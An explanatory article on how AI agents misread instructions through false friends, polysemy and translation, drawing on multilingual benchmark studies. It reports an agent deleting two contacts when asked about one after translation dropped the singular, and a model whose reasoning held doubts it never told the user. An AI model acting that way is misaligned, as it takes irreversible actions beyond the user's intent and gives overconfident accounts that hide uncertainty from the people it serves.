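# How AI systems should resolve instructions made ambiguous by translation and polysemy

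## What makes a word in a request ambiguous across languages and fields?

A request is ambiguous when it has two or more plausible readings that call for different answers or actions. People give instructions to AI systems, including agents, which are models that use tools to do things such as send an email or change a reservation. They write these instructions in everyday language, which is full of words with several meanings. The difficulty grows when people write in a second language, when software translates their words, or when a word means different things in a laboratory and a shop. A system can respond to an ambiguous request by asking what the writer meant, offering more than one reading, or acting on its best guess.

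A German speaker writing in English might tell a travel agent system to "eventually cancel the hotel booking." In English, "eventually" means at some later point, so the user has decided to cancel and only the date is open. The similar-looking German word "eventuell" means "possibly", and a German speaker who carries that meaning over into English is saying "perhaps cancel" and has decided nothing yet. COERLL's *Falsche Freunde*, a list of misleading English-German pairs that the University of Texas publishes for learners, includes "eventuell" and translates "eventually" as "endlich" or "schliesslich". The agent should pick a date and cancel if the user meant "later", but keep the room until it hears more if the user meant "perhaps".

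### Senses, related and unrelated

A sense is one of the meanings a word can have. Falkum and Vicente's *Polysemy* defines polysemy as one word form having several related senses, as in drawing a line, reading a line and waiting in a line. In homonymy, unrelated meanings share a form, such as "coach" for a bus and for a sports instructor.

The line between polysemy and homonymy is hard to fix because it depends on which meanings count as related. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, reviews the usual tests. Speakers' intuitions differ, and etymology connects senses that nobody today feels are connected. Some psychologists look instead at whether the mind stores the meanings under one entry or several, and by that test many supposedly polysemous words are homonyms. An agent can mostly ignore this dispute. "Book a coach for Saturday" is risky whatever the word's history, because "coach"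 could mean a bus or a trainer and the agent could book the wrong one.

How a word's senses come to be related matters for translation. Liu describes a common pattern in which the word for a thing also comes to mean something associated with it, as "lamb" means both the animal and its meat, and reports that such patterns may hold across cultures. Senses that develop from metaphor are less regular and often belong to a single language. English speakers can say that a bank card expired and that a person expired, but another language may need a different verb for each.

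Linguists often treat most nouns, verbs and adjectives as polysemous. Polysemy is useful because, as *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) puts the standard argument, ambiguity lets a smaller vocabulary cover a wider range of meanings. But it also makes more work for whoever has to determine which sense is meant.

The neighbouring words usually show which sense of a word is meant. *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting* (Bhattacharya, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "tank", which means an armoured vehicle in "U.S. Army tank" and a container in "water tank". Word-sense disambiguation is the task of working out from context which sense a writer meant. In the standard form of the task, a system sees a word in a sentence and picks its sense from a fixed list. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and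 colleagues, 2026) used this form to compare 57 models, and the best models now get about 95% of English items right.

This kind of test does not detect the problem in the hotel request. An English list of senses for "eventually" does not include "perhaps", so a model could choose correctly from the list and still misunderstand the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) defines ambiguity as a property of signs relative to a language, so that "leaped" does not count as ambiguous just because it sounds like a German word for "loved". By that definition, "eventually" is not ambiguous between "later" and "perhaps" in English. The request is still ambiguous, because the person who wrote it may have had German in mind.

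"Eventually" and "eventuell" are false friends, words that look the same or nearly so in two languages but mean different things. Some false friends share an ancestor and drifted apart in meaning, while others are unrelated. *Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces Indonesian "polisi" to the Dutch word for police and Malay "polisi" to the English word "policy". The paper's title comes from "selamat pagi", which means "good morning" in Indonesian but which a Tagalog speaker could take as thanks addressed to a stingray.

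### Vagueness and missing information

Ambiguity is different from vagueness, though people often call both "ambiguous", and the hotel request has both problems. Even if the user meant "later" by "eventually", the word is vague because it's unclear whether next week is late enough or the morning of arrival is too late. Vague words usually have borderline cases. "Bald" has only one meaning, but some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. "Bat" is ambiguous because it has two distinct meanings, though it's fairly clear what each one covers.

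If a user has two hotel bookings, the phrase "the hotel booking" means the same thing for either one, but the user hasn't specified which. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a speaker with three sisters announces a visit to "one of my sisters", and listeners understand the words without knowing which city the speaker is going to. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) applies this idea to agents, calling a request underspecified when its words and the available context together do not determine what the agent should do. The same words can therefore be underspecified in one context but not in another. If the user's account shows only one booking, the agent can identify it without asking.

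These distinctions are useful because each problem requires a different repair. Resolving vagueness requires a cut-off, such as a date, and filling in a missing detail requires a fact that may be in a calendar. Resolving ambiguity requires choosing between readings. A calendar won't directly show whether the user meant "later" or "perhaps", though it might show a second reservation for the same night, which would be a strong hint.

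The categories overlap in practice. An ambiguous word that context fails to settle also leaves the agent without enough information to act. Some requests seem ambiguous but only omit a detail that the setting supplies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, an order for filet mignon does not specify cooked or raw. The term means the same thing in a restaurant and at a butcher's, but a diner would complain about getting the meat raw, while the butcher's customer would expect it raw.

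### Words that change with the language, the field or the country

False friends can share some of their meanings. "Pelatih" means "trainer" in both Indonesian and Malay, but Cahyawijaya and colleagues note that in Malay it can also mean "trainee". If an Indonesian speaker tells an agent to send the exam answers to every "pelatih", the only plausible recipients are the trainers, but a Malay speaker could mean the trainers or the trainees. Partial overlap is harder to catch than a case like "pagi", because the shared sense is right most of the time and nothing in the word signals the other one.

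Problems also arise when one language uses a single word for two meanings and another language has a word for each. English "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, but Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that Spanish uses "banco" for the first and "orilla" for the second. A translator into Spanish has to decide which is meant before translating the word, and if they choose "orilla", the Spanish reader has no reason to suspect that the original could have meant a financial institution.

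Some words mean different things to people who share a language. In ordinary English, a "significant" difference is a large or important one, but in statistics it is one that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. *The Lay Public's Misinterpretation of the Meaning of 'Significant'* (Tromovitch, 2015) illustrates this with an invented study of where people sit in a hall. A difference of half an IQ point between the left and right sides is not statistically significant with 1,000 people on each side, but it is with 10,000, even though it is still trivial.

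Tromovitch asked 1,103 American adults what scientists mean by "significant". Only 5.8% gave a roughly correct answer. Among the 611 who had a multiple-choice version, 8.5% chose correctly, about half the rate expected from guessing, because around half chose an everyday meaning, "large" or "important". So when a manager asks for "the significant differences between our two branches", the statistical reading is possible but should not be the default. Knowing the user's education helps less than one might hope. Nine of the fifteen respondents with doctorates who answered the multiple-choice question also got it wrong, although the group is tiny and Tromovitch did not record their fields.

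The verb "to table" is harder to interpret than "tank" because its two senses are nearly opposite and occur in the same kind of meeting. Language Log's *Drifting tables* quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, which lists one sense, common outside the United States, of putting something forward for discussion and another, chiefly American, of postponing or shelving it. Official usage in both countries matches these definitions. The UK Parliament's *Table (tabling)* describes formally putting forward a question, motion or amendment. In the US Senate's glossary, under *table, motion to*, agreeing to such a motion is equivalent to defeating the question. "Table the parking motion on Thursday" is correct English in both London and Washington. The word after "tank" shows which sense is meant, but the words around "table" concern committee business in either sense, so the best evidence is where the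 user works.

### Four ways the wrong sense gets in

Words like these cause errors in different ways, and it helps to know which applies to a given request, because that determines where to look for evidence of the error.

The error in the hotel request occurs when the user, writing in a second language, picks a word under the influence of the first. The model receives grammatical English, and the only clues lie outside the sentence, such as earlier messages in German, a German address or similar slips. COERLL's list has many other words that could cause trouble in a request. German "übersehen" means to overlook, not to oversee; "spenden" means to donate, not to spend; and a German "Billion" is an English trillion.

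A translation layer, meaning a system that translates a user's words before the answering model receives them, can introduce an error even when the original wording is clear. If the traveller had written "eventuell" ("possibly") in a German sentence, a translation layer could still have turned it into "eventually", and a model that received only the English would lack the one word that could have settled the meaning. Similarly, if an English user asks about a financial bank and the layer translates the word as "orilla" ("riverbank"), a Spanish-language model will answer about a river.

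Even without a translation step, a model sometimes favours the sense a word has in the language that dominates its training data. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) gives the example of French "cravate", which means a necktie but has none of the other senses of English "tie". One model wrote a French sentence in which trees were bound together with "cravates". Badanin and colleagues had a model translate 100 English words with many senses into nine languages, asked 16 models to list five meanings of each translation, and checked the answers against dictionaries of the target language. About 70% of the meanings that failed the check appeared in English dictionaries, which suggests that English is the main source of the error. Asking for exactly five meanings pushes models to invent some when a word has only two or three, and listing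 meanings is a different task from following an instruction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of how often it makes a model misread a request. Cahyawijaya and colleagues found a similar bias towards languages with more training text when they tested 2024 models on false friends.

Part of the ambiguity may come from how a model stores words. A language model represents each entry in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and two languages that spell a word alike may share one entry for it. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) compared Dutch-English models with shared and separate entries for false friends, which are words that look alike but differ in meaning. The models' representations of the Dutch and English uses were further apart when each language had its own entry. When the entry is shared, both meanings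 start from the same embedding, but the model can still use context to recover the right sense.

The last source of ambiguity arises when the model writes its output, because some languages require details that others let a writer omit. Gender is the best-studied case. An English user can ask for a letter about "the new doctor" without saying whether the doctor is a man or a woman, but a letter in a language that marks gender on the noun usually has to specify. *ConGA* (2026) tested two models on English text with no cue to the person's gender, and both mostly chose the masculine. *Translate With Care* (2025) examines translation out of languages with no grammatical gender, where a pronoun that covers both "he" and "she" has to become more specific. In these cases the user's words are incomplete rather than strictly ambiguous, and the output states something the user did not.

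### Three possible responses

However the ambiguity arose, the agent in the hotel example has one English sentence with two readings, and it can respond in three ways.

An AI system can ask a clarifying question to find out which reading the user meant, such as "Do you want me to cancel the booking at a later date, or are you still deciding whether to cancel?" The wording needs care, because users with either meaning in mind would answer yes to "Shall I eventually cancel it?"

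The agent can hedge by answering under several readings, or by answering under one and stating its assumption. In this case, it might say, "I have kept the booking for now, because I take you to mean that you might cancel. If you want me to cancel it later, tell me when." The user can then correct the agent, but doesn't have to reply if the assumption is correct.

The agent can also act on the likeliest reading without asking or stating its assumption, and reply "I will cancel the booking on Friday." The user then learns what will happen, but not that the agent had to choose between two meanings. An agent that knew the user was German might make the opposite guess, keep the room and reply only "Understood". A user who had meant "later" would then still believe that the agent was going to cancel the booking.

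## How does translation change what an instruction says?

An agent that receives a translated instruction can only choose among the meanings left in the translation. If a translation layer has already chosen one sense of a word, or dropped the singular that showed the user meant one contact rather than several, the agent starts from an instruction the user never gave. The best-documented cases come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Researchers often make a non-English benchmark by translating an English one, so when an agent passes a task in English and fails it in another language, they can compare the two versions.

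In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta (August 2026) translated the English benchmark from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which is set on a simulated smartphone. The agent receives a request from the phone's owner and works on it using apps such as email, contacts and cabs. It can read and search freely, but a checking program compares every action that changes something on the phone with a list of correct actions.

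For the new version, a language model translated the requests, the text inside the apps and the answer key. Three linguists, native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish, then examined 16 tasks to find out what had gone wrong. In their published cases, Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, attempted each task three times per language. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it can help explain how errors arise but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

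### A wrong sense, a lost direction and a missing singular

One request concerned "events whose titles begin with 'Research'". In English, "title" can mean an event's heading or a person's position at work. The translator chose the second meaning, writing "cargos" in Spanish and the equivalent words in Chinese and Japanese. This is the same kind of error as translating a financial bank as "orilla" (riverbank). The agent then filtered by job title, found nothing, and failed all three runs in each of those languages after passing all three in English.

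The Indonesian version had the same fault. It used "gelar", a title that a person holds, instead of "judul", the heading of a text. The agent still took "gelar" to mean the event's heading and passed every run. In Indonesian, the context was apparently enough of a hint, since a calendar event can't hold a personal title.

Another request asked about "cities I booked a cab to this month". The word "to" limits the answer to destinations. The Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian versions dropped it, and the agent's answer included a city where a ride had started. The Spanish version kept a preposition but attached it to "reservar" (to book), which is not a verb of motion, so the phrase no longer clearly refers to the cab's destination. The agent noticed that the Spanish was ambiguous but still passed only one of three runs. The comparison with English rests on a single completed run, which the agent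 passed, because technical faults cut short the other two.

The most damaging case was "Delete my contact from the US", on a phone with two American contacts. The English request implies one contact, so when the agent found two, it asked which one to delete. It passed all three runs without deleting either contact. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian have no articles and do not require a noun to show whether it is singular or plural, so the translated request can just as naturally mean "my contacts from the US". The agent interpreted it that way, deleted both contacts, and failed every run in the three languages. Spanish does mark number, and the agent passed two of its three Spanish runs. In the run it failed, its search found only one of the two contacts, an error unrelated to translation.

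Only the "titles" case depends on word sense. The cab request lost a relation expressed by a preposition, and the deletion request lost grammatical number. "Contact" meant a person in the address book in every language, so perfect word-sense disambiguation would not have prevented the deletion of the two contacts, and testing whether models know word senses would not have predicted this failure.

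It is debatable whether the deletion request was mistranslated. Caciolai and colleagues classify it as a translation defect, but a plain Chinese rendering of the English does not specify the number of contacts, and a Chinese speaker with two American contacts might well type the same sentence unprompted. If so, the agent's mistake was to treat an unspecified number as "all", which it could also do without translation.

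### Words that have to match the phone's data

A request also has to match what the apps contain. In one of the ambiguity tasks, the owner wanted to save some condos, but the Chinese version of the property app labelled condos in two different ways. Either label might pass as a translation on its own, but because the app used both, the agent could not filter for condos.

*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods of translating 40 agent tasks into Chinese. Translating each piece of text independently broke references between the request, the data and the answer key in eight tasks. Fixing one translation for each shared name and reusing it everywhere reduced that number to three. Adding automated checks and human review reduced it to one, but took more than three times as much computing as the simplest method.

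Agents call tools with values such as a city or a product category. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026), a review of how agents fail outside the laboratory, describes calls in which the agent understands the user and picks the right tool but enters a value in the user's language when the tool accepts only English. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) addresses the same kind of mismatch but holds that a value from the user should stay in the user's language unless the tool's specification says otherwise. Either approach can be right, depending on the value. A message to a friend should stay in Hindi, while a category may have to match an English list, so the agent has to work out which kind of value it is handling.

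English tools can work well in a conversation held in another language. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese customer-service benchmark, kept the conversation in Japanese but switched the telecom tools back to English, and sufficiently capable models did about as well as before. Mixing languages among the tools did more harm in *SEATauBench* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian languages. Average success fell from 0.68 with English-only tool descriptions to 0.55 when some were in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian or Chinese, and most of the drop came with the first added language.

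Names that can be written in more than one script cause a related failure. Out of 939 tasks, Caciolai and colleagues traced 88 failures in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese to such names. Typically the agent searched for one form when the tool expected the other, and in many cases the agent had mentioned both in its reasoning.

### How much agents lose outside English

The full Meta study covers 640 tasks, seven agents and ten languages: Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese, Turkish and Indonesian. A quarter of the tasks test how agents handle ambiguity. Froger and colleagues define these as tasks where the request is impossible, contradictory or ambiguous, and the agent should ask for clarification. The rest test searching, carrying out long sequences of actions, and adapting to changes.

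Every agent did worse in other languages than in English. The gap ranged from 8.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for one of the two Qwen models. The scores below give the percentage of tasks an agent solved at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | All tasks, English | All tasks, other languages | Ambiguity tasks, English | Ambiguity tasks, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 71.6 | 59.7 |
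| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 41.4 | 31.8 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 42.8 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 36.9 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 44.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 24.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 23.1 | 13.6 |

Ambiguity was the hardest category for every agent, even in English, where most of the agents failed most of the ambiguity tasks. Scores on those tasks were between 6.2 and 14.0 points lower outside English, which is roughly in line with the overall loss, so translation does not seem to affect ambiguous requests much more than others.

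Allowing three attempts is generous, since a real user gives an instruction once. On single attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 58.0% of ambiguity runs in English. In the other languages, its pass rate ranged from 49.3% in Spanish to 35.3% in Italian, slightly below the 35.9% in Japanese. Italian marks singular and plural and uses the Latin alphabet, so missing plurals and unfamiliar scripts cannot fully explain the lower scores outside English.

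Longer reasoning did not close the gap either. Caciolai and colleagues reran Claude Opus 4.7 in English, Italian, Japanese and Turkish at two high reasoning settings. At the higher setting, its scores on ambiguity tasks in the other three languages were still an average of 9.6 points below its English scores.

### How much of the loss is the translator's fault?

Caciolai and colleagues had an AI system classify the causes of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, comparing failed runs with successful English runs of the same task where there were any. The system attributed 55% of the gap to mistakes by the agent, 35% to translation defects and 10% to grading errors. If a bad translation caused the agent's mistake, the system counted it as a translation defect. Five human reviewers checked 140 of these classifications and agreed with 128.

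The split between failures caused by translation and those caused by the agent depends heavily on which failures are counted. A mistranslated word is present on every run, while a model's error may occur on only some. Translation was responsible for 59% of failures on tasks the agent never solved in the other language, compared with 12% on tasks it solved on some runs. Counting only tasks that went from three passes in English to none in the other language would attribute about 55% of the failures to translation and about 33% to the agent, almost the reverse of the published result.

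The study also estimates that translation made only 6.4% of all combinations of task and language unsolvable. That figure is good enough to show that the benchmark mostly measures the agents, but it underestimates how often translation changed an instruction, because the study counts any task the agent solved at least once, including the "gelar" request, as free of translation faults.

A study using a different method found that translation had a much larger effect. In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (April 2026) had human linguists correct machine translations of 165 questions in each of five languages, and tested three models before and after the corrections. Scores rose by 10.9 to 32.7 points.

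In their opening example, though, the problem is a mistranslated answer key, not a misunderstood instruction. The question asked for a three-letter Olympic country code, and the correct answer was "CUB", for Cuba, but machine translation had turned the answer key into the Arabic word for a lion cub. An agent that understood the question and replied "CUB" would have lost the mark.

The linguists did more than fix translation errors. They rewrote a question about returning bottles on an American road trip so that it took place in Korea, with Korean roads, metric units and a Korean recycling scheme. They also adjusted questions that had become easier or harder in translation. The rise in scores therefore reflects all of these changes together. After the editing, GPT-5.4 came within 3.1 points of its English score in German, but Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 30.3 points lower in Arabic than in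 English.

The causes are easier to separate in MGSM, a school maths test of 250 English problems that professional translators put into ten languages in 2022. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a surprising gap for a language with so much training text. Peter, Vilar and colleagues found two causes and fixed each separately in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (November 2025).

One cause was the program that read the answers. It deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, so an answer written "2.000", meaning two thousand, came out as 2. Fixing the program alone raised the French score to 90.0%. The other cause was the text of the questions, and correcting the text alone raised the score to 88.0%. With both fixed, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French and 99.6% in English, a gap of 1.2 points.

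Number formats explain about 10 of the 16.4 points that disappeared, and problems in the questions explain about 6. These figures shift by less than half a point depending on which repair comes first. Mistranslation accounts for only part of the 6 points, because Peter and colleagues also reworded 22 English questions that were wrong or unclear, along with their translations. In German, by contrast, the new answer-reading program made no difference to GPT-5's score, which rose from 93.6% to 99.6% entirely because of the corrected questions.

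Differences between the studies explain some of the apparent contradiction in these results. GPT-5 can solve nearly every problem in MGSM, so most of its remaining errors were bound to come from faults in the test. A Gaia2 task requires a long chain of actions, which gives a model many chances to make mistakes even when the translation is good. The Meta translators also used a table of fixed terms to keep requests and app data consistent, whereas Kim and colleagues set out to repair a translation full of mismatches. Rerunning a test after correction measures the combined effect of all the edits, while sorting failures one by one assigns each a single cause.

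The gap also persists with more careful translation and newer models. Kuang and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in 23 languages. All five completed fewer tasks in languages with little training text, such as Khmer and Telugu, than in languages with a lot. Reviewers also gave the translations into those languages lower quality scores, so poorer translation may still explain some of the difference. Only 3 to 5% of the failures they sampled were labelled as explicitly language-related, but each run received only one primary error label, so a failure that began with a misread request could easily have been labelled as a wrong answer instead.

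Benchmark builders need to remove mistranslations as contamination, but for users whose words pass through a translation layer, those mistranslations are real failures. A Spanish speaker writing directly to the agent would ask for the event's "título" and not encounter the "cargos" error. The 35% matters most to people who depend on a translator, and the 55% to everyone who writes in a language other than English.

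### When nothing is left to ask about

An agent has reason to ask for clarification when it sees two plausible readings, or when the request conflicts with what it finds. Translation can remove both reasons. The Spanish word "cargos" can't mean the heading of an event, so the translated sentence loses that reading. If the translation drops the singular from "my contact", the request no longer conflicts with an address book that lists two.

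The mistranslated German maths questions all read normally. "How many girls are not in the girl scout?" lost its "not". An instruction to round prices to the nearest dollar became an instruction to round them up. An orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon became one that cost five times less. A model that reads the German correctly will answer the wrong question, because nothing in the text shows the mistake. Professional human translators made these errors, so better translation software would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

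Such an error is noticed only if the wrong reading conflicts with something else. In another German question, the translator wrote "Thursday" for "Tuesday", but most models inferred the intended day and solved it anyway. The search for events by job title returned nothing, which might have prompted a careful agent to reread the request. But when an agent wrongly deletes two contacts, the tool reports success, and the user discovers the mistake later, when looking for a phone number.

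Translation sometimes makes a clear request ambiguous instead, as with the Spanish cab booking. This is a nuisance, but the agent can notice the ambiguity and ask for clarification.

A clarifying question may not help if it goes back through the same translator. Suppose an English speaker asks for events filtered by "titles", and the request reaches a Spanish-language agent as "cargos" (job titles). If the agent asks whether the user really wants to filter by "cargos", the translator could turn the word back into "titles". The user would say yes, and both sides would believe they had settled the matter. A question that describes the result, such as whether to check the event's name or the attendees' jobs, is more likely to keep its meaning in translation.

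The direction of translation also matters. A user writing in Chinese can ask an agent to delete American contacts without indicating whether they mean one or several, but an English translation has to choose between "my contact" and "my contacts". If the translation uses the singular, the agent will probably find two and ask which to delete, whereas the plural gives it clear permission to delete both, even though the user didn't specify a number.

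### What the original text would and would not fix

The obvious remedy is to send the agent the user's own words along with the translation. In all three smartphone cases, the original contains the cue that the translation lost: "titles" next to "events", "to" after "cab", and a singular "contact". The cases suggest this remedy but do not test it, because the agents in the Meta study received only the translated request, without the English original.

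The original helps only if the model understands it. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) traces most of the gap between languages to failures to understand the question. Supplying an English translation only when the model's reasoning showed signs of such a failure narrowed the gap. Replacing the translation with the original could therefore make matters worse in a language the model knows poorly, so sending both is safer.

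A model that receives the original may also translate it while reasoning. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* that reasoning models tend to reason in English whatever the language of the question. They tested QwQ-32B, an open model from 2025, on MGSM and used a second model to judge which wrong answers came from translation errors in the reasoning. These errors accounted for 30% of wrong answers in languages with plenty of training text and 77% in languages with little. MGSM itself contains mistranslated questions, which may have made those judgments less accurate. Reasoning in English still produced more correct answers overall, so forbidding it would probably do more harm than good.

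A model may express doubt about the wording in its reasoning without telling the user. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which a model's reasoning expresses doubt about a Swahili question and considers other interpretations, but the final answer is wrong and stated confidently, with no mention of the doubt. The model had the original text but did not ask for clarification.

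Some information is missing from the original itself. The Chinese user's sentence does not specify how many contacts to delete. Passing it on would at least show the agent that the number is open, which an English translation would hide. The German speaker typed "eventually" in English, so the original sentence is itself misleading.

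## Can models tell which sense of a word is meant?

Even when a user's words reach the model unchanged, it has to work out which sense of each word is meant. Models can usually do this in English. Philippov and colleagues found that the best models pick the right sense from a dictionary list about 95% of the time. Models have more trouble with words that look the same in two languages, rare senses, and words whose meaning depends on the field.

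### How the stingray test works

Cahyawijaya and colleagues built StingrayBench to test whether models detect when a word belongs to the wrong language. It has 705 items in four language pairs: English-German, Indonesian-Malay, Indonesian-Tagalog, and Chinese-Japanese. The shared word is a false friend in 446 of the items. In the other 259, it is what the researchers call a true cognate, a word that means the same in both languages.

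One item uses the word "pagi", which means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog. An Indonesian speaker wrote a sentence meaning "This morning, I feel so happy." A Tagalog speaker translated it correctly, then replaced "umaga", the Tagalog word for morning, with "pagi". The new sentence reads roughly as "Today's stingray, I feel happy," so the item pairs a sensible Indonesian sentence with a nonsensical Tagalog one. Most false friends appear in two items, one built from each language. True cognates need no replacement, so both sentences make sense.

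Models perform two tasks. In the first, a model gets both sentences and either picks the more appropriate one or labels both appropriate, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. In the second, it gets one sentence and labels its use of the word correct or incorrect, so random guessing would be right half the time.

Two scores summarise the results for a language pair. Call the model's accuracy in the two languages *a* and *b*, and plot them as a point on a graph. The comprehension score is the point's distance from the origin, scaled so that a perfect model gets 1:

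comprehension = √((*a*² + *b*²) / 2)

The bias score measures how far the point's direction is from the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal. It is 0 on the diagonal and reaches 1 or −1 when the model gets everything wrong in one language. A model with 80% accuracy in Indonesian and 40% in Tagalog would have a comprehension score of 0.63 and a bias of 0.41 towards Indonesian.

Neither score means much alone. A model that was perfect in Indonesian and always wrong in Tagalog would get 0.71 for comprehension, slightly more than a model with 70% accuracy in both. A model that guessed in both languages would show no bias.

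Several of the 2024 models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5, averaged at least 90% for comprehension on true cognates, but most models were close to guessing on false friends. A model that always answered "both" in the first task would get every true cognate right and every false friend wrong, so the high scores on true cognates are less impressive than they look.

Models had more trouble telling Indonesian from Malay than Indonesian from Tagalog, even though training data usually contains more Malay than Tagalog. Larger models did not do clearly better. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suspect the difficulty comes from how similar Indonesian and Malay are. When most of a sentence could belong to either language, the words around a false friend give little help.

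A wrong answer on StingrayBench isn't always a bad sign for an assistant. The benchmark measures whether a model interprets words by their meanings in the language of the sentence, but people writing in a second language sometimes need it to consider what a similar word means in their first. Suppose a model takes the Tagalog sentence as an Indonesian speaker's slip, understands "this morning", and accepts both sentences. That counts as an error on the test, but the same approach would help the German traveller who typed "eventually" and meant "perhaps".

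### Newer models still miss many false friends

*When Similar Means Different* (Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni, 2026) reports a similar test of more recent models on Arabic and Hebrew. The two languages share many roots whose meanings have diverged. For example, the same root gives Arabic its word for meat and Hebrew its word for bread. As in StingrayBench, the model sees a sentence in each language and decides whether only the first, only the second, or both make sense. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the sixteen models.

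| Model | Words with a shared meaning | False friends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 91.5 | 50.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.7 | 58.0 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was barely better than guessing on false friends. GPT-5.4 scored 22 points higher but still got more than two in five wrong. When Gemma 4 got a false friend wrong, it usually accepted the misused word by saying that both sentences were fine.

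A model that can identify two words as differing in meaning may still miss a mistake. In a separate task, Liang and colleagues gave models only the pair of words and asked whether they were true cognates, false friends or loanwords. GPT-4o recognised 71.4% of the false friends, twice its score on the sentences. GPT-5.4 did better on the sentences, recognising 57.7% of the false friends there and 47.0% in isolation.

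The scores also drop sharply when the same sentences are written differently. Arabic and Hebrew writers normally leave out short vowels. Adding marks for them gives the reader more information, yet it cut GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on the sentences from 79.0% to 33.1%. Putting the sentences into Latin letters cut it to 24.3%, which is worse than guessing. A program did that conversion, and its spellings may differ from the ones used by the many people who type Arabic in Latin letters.

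Some of the labels are also debatable. A second linguist checked a sample of the true cognates and false friends and agreed with the first on 85% of them. Such disagreements could explain some of the models' errors, but probably not a 30-point gap between the two kinds of word.

Languages with plenty of training text have the same problem. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) tested five open models on words that English shares with Spanish, French or German, such as "gift", which means "poison" in German. The models often did worse than random guessing at telling the two meanings apart. Their success at sorting words in isolation was also uncorrelated with how well they understood the meanings, much as GPT-4o's two scores on Arabic and Hebrew led to different conclusions.

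Bilingual people have a milder form of this problem. Tanwar and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which German speakers read English sentences ending in a word like "gift", then judged whether another string of letters was a real word. They were slower when the second word was related to the German meaning of the first. Watching a film in German beforehand strengthened the interference. A user who has just written emails in German may therefore be more likely to use a German meaning in an English request, which gives an assistant another reason to look at earlier messages.

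### Meanings that spill over from English

A model can also give a word a sense it has only in another language, as when one used the French word for a necktie in a sentence about tying up trees. Badanin and colleagues call this spilling. Across nine languages, the average share of meanings that failed their dictionary check ranged from 20% for Apertus-70B to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Every model had to list five meanings, so even a perfect one would score 40% on a word with only three. Badanin and colleagues therefore present the rates as a relative measure. The ranking seems reliable, since it changed little when they used a different model as the judge.

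The differences between languages are harder to trust. GPT-4.1 had a rate of 42.6% in Spanish but 14.4% in Italian and 18.0% in French. Spanish has far more training text than Italian, so a model is unlikely to be weaker in Spanish. As one explanation, Badanin and colleagues suggest that their Spanish dictionary covered fewer meanings, which would have led the judge to reject some correct ones. The judge also disagreed with native speakers on nearly a quarter of the meanings they checked.

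### Rare senses

Most words have one or two common senses and several rare ones. Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *DiBiMT*, studied how translation systems handle the rare ones. They collected 667 English sentences, each with one ambiguous word, and listed good and bad translations of that word in eight languages. For "shot" in "He poured a shot of whiskey", the good Italian translations include "goccio" (a drop), and the bad ones include "sparo" (a gunshot) and "iniezione" (an injection). A program then checks a system's translation for these words.

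The sentences are deliberately hard. On average, the ambiguous word has more than ten senses, and the sentence uses about the fifth most common one. Martelli and colleagues tested 22 systems in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 did best, getting 71.1% correct, ahead of the translation services DeepL (65.7%) and Google Translate (56.9%).

All the systems did poorly on rare senses. Accuracy was on average 34.5 points lower for a word's rarest senses than for its most common one, and the drop was almost as large for the ten best systems as for the others. Better systems did have an advantage on words with many senses. About half of the wrong choices were the word's most common sense, and about three-quarters were more common than the right sense. For example, "The ship will call in Honolulu tomorrow" means that the ship will stop there, but many systems translated "call" as giving a name or getting in touch.

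In some cases the system could produce the right word but ranked a wrong one higher. Translation systems usually compare several candidate sentences and output the one they score as most probable. Martelli and colleagues made one of Meta's NLLB models keep 100 candidates for each sentence. Accuracy would have been 68.2% if someone who knew the answer had picked from those candidates. The model's own choices reached 54.0%, hardly better than the 52.4% it got with only one candidate. It often still chose the word's more common sense when the candidates included a better translation.

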